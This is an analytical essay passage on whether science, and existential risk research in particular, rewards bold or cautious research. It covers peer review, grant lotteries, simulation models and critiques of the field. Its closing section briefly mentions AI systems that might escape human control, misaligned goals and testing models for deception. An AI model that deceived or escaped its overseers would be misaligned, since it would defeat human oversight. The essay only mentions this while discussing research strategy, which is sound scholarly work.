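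Reviewers are also inconsistent, which is a different fault from being conservative. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, cites an analysis of an Australian health funder. Nicholas Graves and colleagues drew repeated random samples from the reviewers' scores to create 1,000 hypothetical panel decisions for each proposal. Of the 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 won every time. This inconsistency might sometimes help an unusual proposal win funding, but its author could hardly rely on that.

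### Too much creativity?

Unlike Currie, the philosopher Alexander Bird suspects that scientific institutions reward creativity too much. In *The tension between creativity and truth*, a 2018 conference paper, he argues that the more imaginative an idea is, the less likely it is to be true, and that creativity is easier to produce and recognise than truth. His evidence is the replication crisis, in which many published results in psychology and biomedicine did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiments. He says possible causes include journal policies, the testing of too many false hypotheses, and p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result passes the usual statistical threshold.

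Testing unlikely ideas can make a larger share of positive findings false, as an invented example shows. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests detect 80% of true effects and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. They get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive findings are wrong. If they become more adventurous and only 20 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, they get 16 correct positive results and 49 false ones, so about 75% are wrong.

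Bird and Currie could both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. A psychologist can run a standard kind of experiment on a standard topic and publish a startling result that isn't true. Currie would call that search cold, even though the claim is exciting. The two philosophers also draw opposite lessons from journals. Currie thinks journals' preference for certain results keeps researchers on safe questions, while Bird sees journal policies as a sign that science prizes creativity over truth. But Bird's argument does create a difficulty for Currie's proposal, because a field that encourages more unlikely ideas without checking them more strictly should expect to publish more mistakes.

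Registered Reports are one reform that might appeal to both of them. Before anyone knows a study's results, a journal using this format reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study. Researchers then have less reason to manipulate their data, and a null result no longer keeps them from publishing. But Gross and Bergstrom point out that peers still have to approve the plan, which could work against researchers whose views are far from the mainstream.

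### Grants by lottery

A more radical way around cautious reviewers is to award some grants at random. Avin, who worked with Currie at CSER, tested this by adding a central funder to a landscape model. Simulated scientists win grants lasting two to seven years, complete a project, and then compete with newcomers for the next grant. Under his version of peer review, the funder can judge only proposals within two squares of past or present work. It chooses the most promising of these and rejects any it can't judge. Under a lottery, every proposal has the same chance.

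Over 50 simulated years, the lottery and a mixed scheme called triage both produced more significant discoveries than peer review on landscapes of 100 × 100 squares or larger. Triage awarded half the grants by review and half by lottery among proposals too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge. In the fullest version of the model, a major discovery makes similar projects less valuable and opens a promising area elsewhere, so a funder that stays close to past successes misses many valuable projects.

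The results depend heavily on how far the simulated reviewers can see. Avin set this at two squares, partly because of Boudreau's findings. The lottery's advantage is less secure if reviewers can see further, although triage still beat peer review at four or five squares. The simulated reviewers also never take a chance on an unfamiliar proposal, whereas real reviewers sometimes do. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model.

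Sakamoto objects more specifically to how Avin's model treats newcomers. In that model, scientists who fail to win a grant leave, and newcomers replace them at random points on the landscape. The lottery therefore constantly brings in people with fresh ideas, whereas most real newcomers trained in an existing laboratory and work on something similar. Sakamoto's own model varies the chance that a newcomer comes from another discipline. It also compares lotteries with baseline funding, which gives every scientist a small, equal amount. Under either scheme, the funder can award part of the money by competition.

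When fewer than about 20% of newcomers came from outside, baseline funding clearly did better than the lottery. Scientists who lost the lottery too many times dropped out, and students of the survivors replaced them, so everyone ended up in the same few areas. Baseline funding kept scientists working long enough to get through an unpromising area and find something beyond it. When more newcomers came from outside, the lottery did very slightly better. In both cases, it was usually best to award some of the money by competition. However, Sakamoto assumes that a scientist with half the money can do half the work, and in a field with expensive equipment, an equal share might be too small to pay for any work.

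Several funders have tried lotteries. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes three programmes that came to use random selection to encourage novel ideas. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and another New Zealand programme changed their methods in 2017. But real lotteries are more limited than the simulated one. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, know of no funder that has drawn winners without some prior review. Some funders use the draw only to break ties between proposals that a panel considers equally good, and in Feliciani and colleagues' simulations this made no meaningful difference compared with ordinary peer review. This is unsurprising, since a panel can still keep a strange proposal it dislikes out of the draw.

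Lotteries may not save much work either. Sakamoto mentions a 2020 survey by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, in which applicants reported spending as much time on their proposals after a lottery was introduced as before. We can't tell from either result whether lottery winners do bolder research. To find out, someone would need to follow winners and losers for years and compare what they worked on, ideally in a scheme where reviewers remove only the hopeless proposals.

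### Protecting the people in the trials

Trials of reforms like these could damage careers, so Currie wants safety nets for the participants. Someone who spends three years on an odd project under an experimental scheme will then apply for jobs through the usual process, against people with more publications. Currie doesn't say what the safety nets would be. One possibility is a guaranteed salary for some years after the trial, and baseline funding would give a whole field some of the same protection.

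Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests a difficulty with this, since people whose income doesn't depend on results have less reason to work hard. The difficulty is smaller in a trial, where the organisers can track what participants do. If the organisers can see effort, the model implies that they can pay everyone the same and still have participants take the amount of risk that is best for science. The harder problem comes afterwards, when participants apply to departments that took no part in the trial and can judge them only by their publication lists.

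## Does the study of existential risk need more creative research?

Reforms that put scientists' careers at risk would be easier to justify if existential risk research needed bolder work. Currie tries to show that it does by describing four features of existential risks. He thinks the risks share enough of these features for the field to face a typical set of difficulties, though he doesn't think every risk has all four.

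### Four features of existential risks

Many existential risks are unprecedented, which makes them hard to model because researchers usually need several examples. They often have these for natural dangers, since asteroid strikes and eruptions leave geological traces. Humanity's survival is also evidence about natural risks. Currie estimates that humans have survived for about 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. If natural events had a 0.3% chance of wiping people out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower (ignoring the complication that only survivors can make this calculation). Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, warn that such estimates assume people are no more vulnerable now than they were in the Stone Age. Researchers have no comparable record for engineered organisms.

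The second feature is that the risks involve what Currie and the philosopher Kirsten Walsh call "wild" systems. The parts of a wild system affect each other so much that it is hard to tell what any one of them does, and outside shocks keep disturbing the whole. Currie's example is an extreme solar flare, which he says would kill the roughly half a million people who are in the air at any moment, knock out every satellite and temporarily remove the ozone layer. It is much harder to work out what would happen as the failures spread through trade, transport, health care and politics and made one another worse.

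Researchers know what they are uncertain about when they study solar flares. But they also face second-order uncertainty, because they don't know which other dangers to consider or which research questions will prove fruitful. In terms of the landscape models, they don't know how many peaks there are or how far the map extends.

The last feature is public attention. Human extinction makes good material for films and newspapers, and a young science will get many things wrong. People might take a mistaken warning too seriously and act rashly, or hear so many warnings that they stop listening. Currie also draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who in 2016 described a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect or mismanage a danger because it is rare. Wiener argues that experts tend to want more regulation of such dangers than the public does, which reverses the usual pattern. People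 find it hard to picture events they have never seen, and their concern can shrink as the number of victims grows. The law also deters people less, since a large enough catastrophe would also destroy the courts and regulators. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the public is so unconcerned, citing surveys that show little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change.

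### Two models for the field

Currie thinks other sciences have coped with similar difficulties. One is conservation biology, which the biologist Michael Soulé described in 1985 as a crisis discipline, comparing it with cancer research. A crisis discipline includes people because they can help bring about a particular result, so conservation biology includes vets and land management experts as well as ecologists. They may have to advise on matters such as the design of a nature reserve before they are satisfied with the underlying theory or data.

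Currie's other model is the historical sciences, which he studied earlier. He thinks they succeed largely because their practitioners speculate. Researchers build scenarios that connect hypotheses about the past, so that evidence for one bears on the others, and the scenarios often suggest new things to test. They use any method that helps, and they make tools and models for particular problems. When an event has no close match, they draw analogies with cases that partly resemble it.

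Currie concludes from these comparisons that existential risk research should be multidisciplinary, pluralistic and opportunistic. He says such a community explores widely instead of herding, so it is creative in his sense. He spends only a few sentences on this step, although the whole argument depends on it.

### From the features to hot search

Schneider, who also raised the objection about unconceived ideas, points out that Currie never says which of the features make hot search worthwhile. Public attention fits the argument least well, because it has no clear bearing on the size of the solution space. Currie instead takes it to show that researchers must communicate delicately.

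The lack of precedents gives hot search some support. If researchers have little evidence for their priors, they have less reason to stay close to them. But they also have less chance of finding out that a distant answer was wrong. Studying wild systems mainly requires people who know different parts of the system. Working out what a solar flare would do to food supplies might take a space physicist, an electrical engineer and someone who understands shipping, and each could do work that is quite ordinary in their own field.

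Second-order uncertainty is the best argument for more creative research, because people who search only near known dangers will probably miss others. Yet Currie says the field should ideally find systematic ways to identify risks, and a systematic search can be a cold one. He mentions a scheme that Avin and colleagues developed at CSER. As Beard and Torres (2024) explain in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, the scheme classifies a global catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads, and the failure to prevent or limit it. With seven levels of critical system, three kinds of spread and four levels of failure, there are 84 combinations, and a team could work through them all without making any leaps. By Currie's definition for communities, the team would still be creative, because it would have explored a wide space. It would miss any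 danger that didn't fit the categories, but a team of bold thinkers might miss it too.

Researchers can also use many methods without searching hot. A palaeontologist can scan a skull, compare it with those of living animals and build a mechanical model of the jaw, all to test a hypothesis that everyone already favours. Currie suggests that we could also think of creativity as the range of evidence people use, which would make the palaeontologist creative. But people often gather several kinds of evidence to rule answers out, so using more kinds can leave them with fewer answers. Making tools for a local problem also takes close knowledge of it, which someone who keeps leaping between problems may never acquire.

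The comparison with the historical sciences has another weakness. Palaeontologists can reasonably speculate because the past has left remains, and someone may dig up a bone that proves them wrong. Researchers who imagine a new technology ending civilisation have no such remains to check the scenario against, and when the event is unlikely, decades without it are only weak evidence against the scenario. Currie accepts that the situations differ somewhat, but the difference he mentions is the tragedy of the uncommons. The shortage of later evidence seems more serious, because such evidence does much to keep speculation in the historical sciences in check.

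### The cost of false alarms

Bolder search would probably turn up more real dangers and more imaginary ones, so its value depends partly on how people respond to warnings. Suppose there are ten serious dangers. A cautious field finds four of them and governments act on 80% of its warnings, so they deal with 3.2 dangers on average. A bolder field finds seven, but it raises so many false alarms that governments act on only 40% of its warnings, and they deal with 2.8. The bolder field does better only if governments act on more than about 46% of its warnings (3.2 ÷ 7). Because a loss of trust also leaves people less protected against real dangers, the badness of extinction doesn't by itself show that bolder search is better.

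Researchers could avoid some of this loss by searching widely for dangers but being selective about which ones they warn of. Murphy's division of creative work would suit them, since some people could propose dangers and others could check them before anyone warned a minister. Currie asks for both hot search and delicate communication, but he doesn't discuss how the first might hinder the second.

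Even a correct warning can do harm. A researcher interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) worried that if someone warns the world about a destructive and easily accessible technology, other academics will want to explore it, and together they will gradually reveal how to build it. This information hazard gives the field a reason to restrict some searches, or at least what it publishes about them.

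The response to a speculative danger may also be dangerous. Cremer and Kemp discuss a 2019 paper in which Bostrom proposes worldwide surveillance to protect against technologies that could devastate civilisation. They fear that aspiring autocrats could use such proposals as an excuse. Speculation that is harmless in palaeontology may therefore need more restraint in a field whose members advise governments.

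### How varied is the field already?

Currie's general evidence of conservatism leaves open how varied existential risk research is. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at CSER respectively, argue that a single "techno-utopian approach" dominates it. They say this approach combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring enhanced or digital forms of life beyond the present human one.
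- Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, regardless of who enjoys it or when.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

Cremer and Kemp think few people would share Bostrom's view that lasting stagnation is an existential catastrophe, even in a fair and sustainable world.

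As evidence of dominance, they report that Bostrom's two best-known papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative framework had 24. They admit the comparison is imperfect, and the papers' ages explain much of the gap. Bostrom's appeared in 2002 and 2013, so they had received about 39 citations per paper per year, which is still nearly five times the alternative's 8.

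Beard and Torres describe a more varied field, at least in recent years. They divide its history into three overlapping waves, the first transhumanist and the second longtermist. Researchers in the third pay more attention to how global systems fail, draw on subjects such as disaster studies and environmental science, and disagree more openly about ethics. But Beard and Torres also say longtermists make up a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority". Both accounts can be true if other approaches exist but have fewer followers and less influence.

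The neglected subjects may be fairly ordinary. Beard and Torres report that Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, distinguishes "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. Sexy risks, such as asteroid strikes or runaway AI, arrive suddenly and belong to an obvious discipline. Unsexy ones, such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity, build up slowly and fall between disciplines. The field could cover erosion by hiring a soil scientist to do conventional research.

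Cremer and Kemp do not cite Currie, but their paper supports one part of his case and counts against another. They want more variety, and they cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers were more accurate than less diverse ones, even when the members of the diverse groups were individually less accurate. But they want the field to rely less on speculation. They complain that researchers often prioritize AI over climate change, although there is far more data on climate change. They also warn that a field looking for one hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction", and they suggest a plausibility test to keep resources away from very improbable dangers. Someone who accepted all this could still want a creative community, in Currie's sense, but would be wary of encouraging creative individuals.

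Cremer and Kemp also describe pressure against criticising the dominant approach. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer describes how people reacted to the paper before it was published. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence to try to do as much good as they can, and its donors have funded much of the field's growth. Cremer writes that the two of them lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. According to the post, some colleagues tried to prevent its publication, and senior scholars said privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose their funding. Cremer adds that the two of them don't know whether these fears were warranted. In the comments, several people who make funding decisions wrote that such criticism wouldn't count against its authors, and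 some offered to fund more of it. Another commenter thought the paper was poorly argued and that this explained most of the hostility.

The fears could have kept people quiet even if no funder would have done what they feared. Beard and Torres also think some critics may have censored themselves, for fear that money would go elsewhere. If so, the field has a kind of conservatism that differs from the one Currie describes. Most scientists might consider trillions of digital minds spread through space a wild subject, but it can be a safe one in a field whose donors take it seriously. If a national research council awarded its grants by lottery, these donors would still have the same influence. Cremer recommends more varied sources of funding, which would address the problem more directly.

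### Do careers discourage warnings?

Currie also worries about incentives for a reason separate from his four features. Scientists who point out dangers in their own field take a personal risk, and money and recruits can quickly leave a technology once it starts to look illegitimate. So the pressures that keep researchers close to the consensus may also discourage them from speaking up about dangers.

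Nathan and Hyams found more evidence of indifference than of fear. They interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists in AI and biotechnology, most of them in the United States and many of them senior. Many strongly preferred technical work to questions of governance, which one senior AI researcher called "boring and distressing". Several said that technical work also paid best, and one described people interested in policy leaving Washington for higher salaries in California. The interviewees generally thought academic incentives worked well, partly because researchers who ignore the rules don't get funding.

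This is weak evidence against Currie's worry. Nathan and Hyams didn't set out to test whether warnings damage careers. They also found their interviewees through contacts and recommendations, and successful people are less likely than others to have suffered for raising an alarm. One scientist did remember resistance. He had helped set up a voluntary consortium of companies that make synthetic DNA, and had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a client who released it.

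The interviews better support bringing disciplines together. Interviewees often worried about fields next to their own. One, used to the safety norms in DNA synthesis, was "amazed" that protein design had none. Nathan and Hyams point out that such outsiders have little influence over a technology while it is still easy to change, and that the people developing it often disregard the influence they have. If this pattern is common, researchers in neighbouring fields should find dangers sooner by working together, without having to be mavericks.

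### Does AI still fit the argument?

AI, the first emerging technology on Currie's list of typical concerns, has changed enormously since he wrote. An AI system that permanently escaped human control would still be unprecedented, but capable AI systems are now common. Researchers can run the same test on a model thousands of times and study how it behaves in ordinary use, so the subject has become more like Currie's fruit-fly biology and less like palaeontology. Systems much more capable than today's still lack precedents, because results from current models may not carry over to them.

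AI is also only partly a wild system. The components of a large model interact in ways that are hard to disentangle, which Currie and Walsh call interference. But a researcher with access to the model can copy it, shut out disturbances and change one part at a time, which nobody can do with the world's food supply. Once companies and governments rely on many such systems at once, their effects become much harder to isolate.

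AI is now firmly on the list of possible dangers, and second-order uncertainty has shifted more towards which of its routes to harm researchers should study. Cremer and Kemp objected in 2021 that leading texts treated AI as a single hazard, although each route to disaster rested on different assumptions about a system nobody had built. Researchers can now check some of those assumptions because much more capable systems are in use. Beard and Torres had already noticed growing interest in nearer dangers, such as malicious use.

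AI gets far more public attention than it did in 2018, and Wiener's explanation for neglect fits less well now, because people who use AI every day don't find it hard to imagine. Researchers' attitudes may have changed too. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees thought only a small minority of AI researchers took seriously the arguments about misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human values). But Nathan and Hyams submitted their paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so that remark is poor evidence about the field today.

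AI still has all four features to some degree, but it now gives researchers more opportunities for cold search than Currie's argument would suggest. A team that tests one model after another for signs of deception is searching methodically, close to a danger it already expects, and it may learn a lot. Wider search matters more for harms that could arise when many AI systems interact with markets, armies and governments, because a team could miss these harms even if it tested every model separately.
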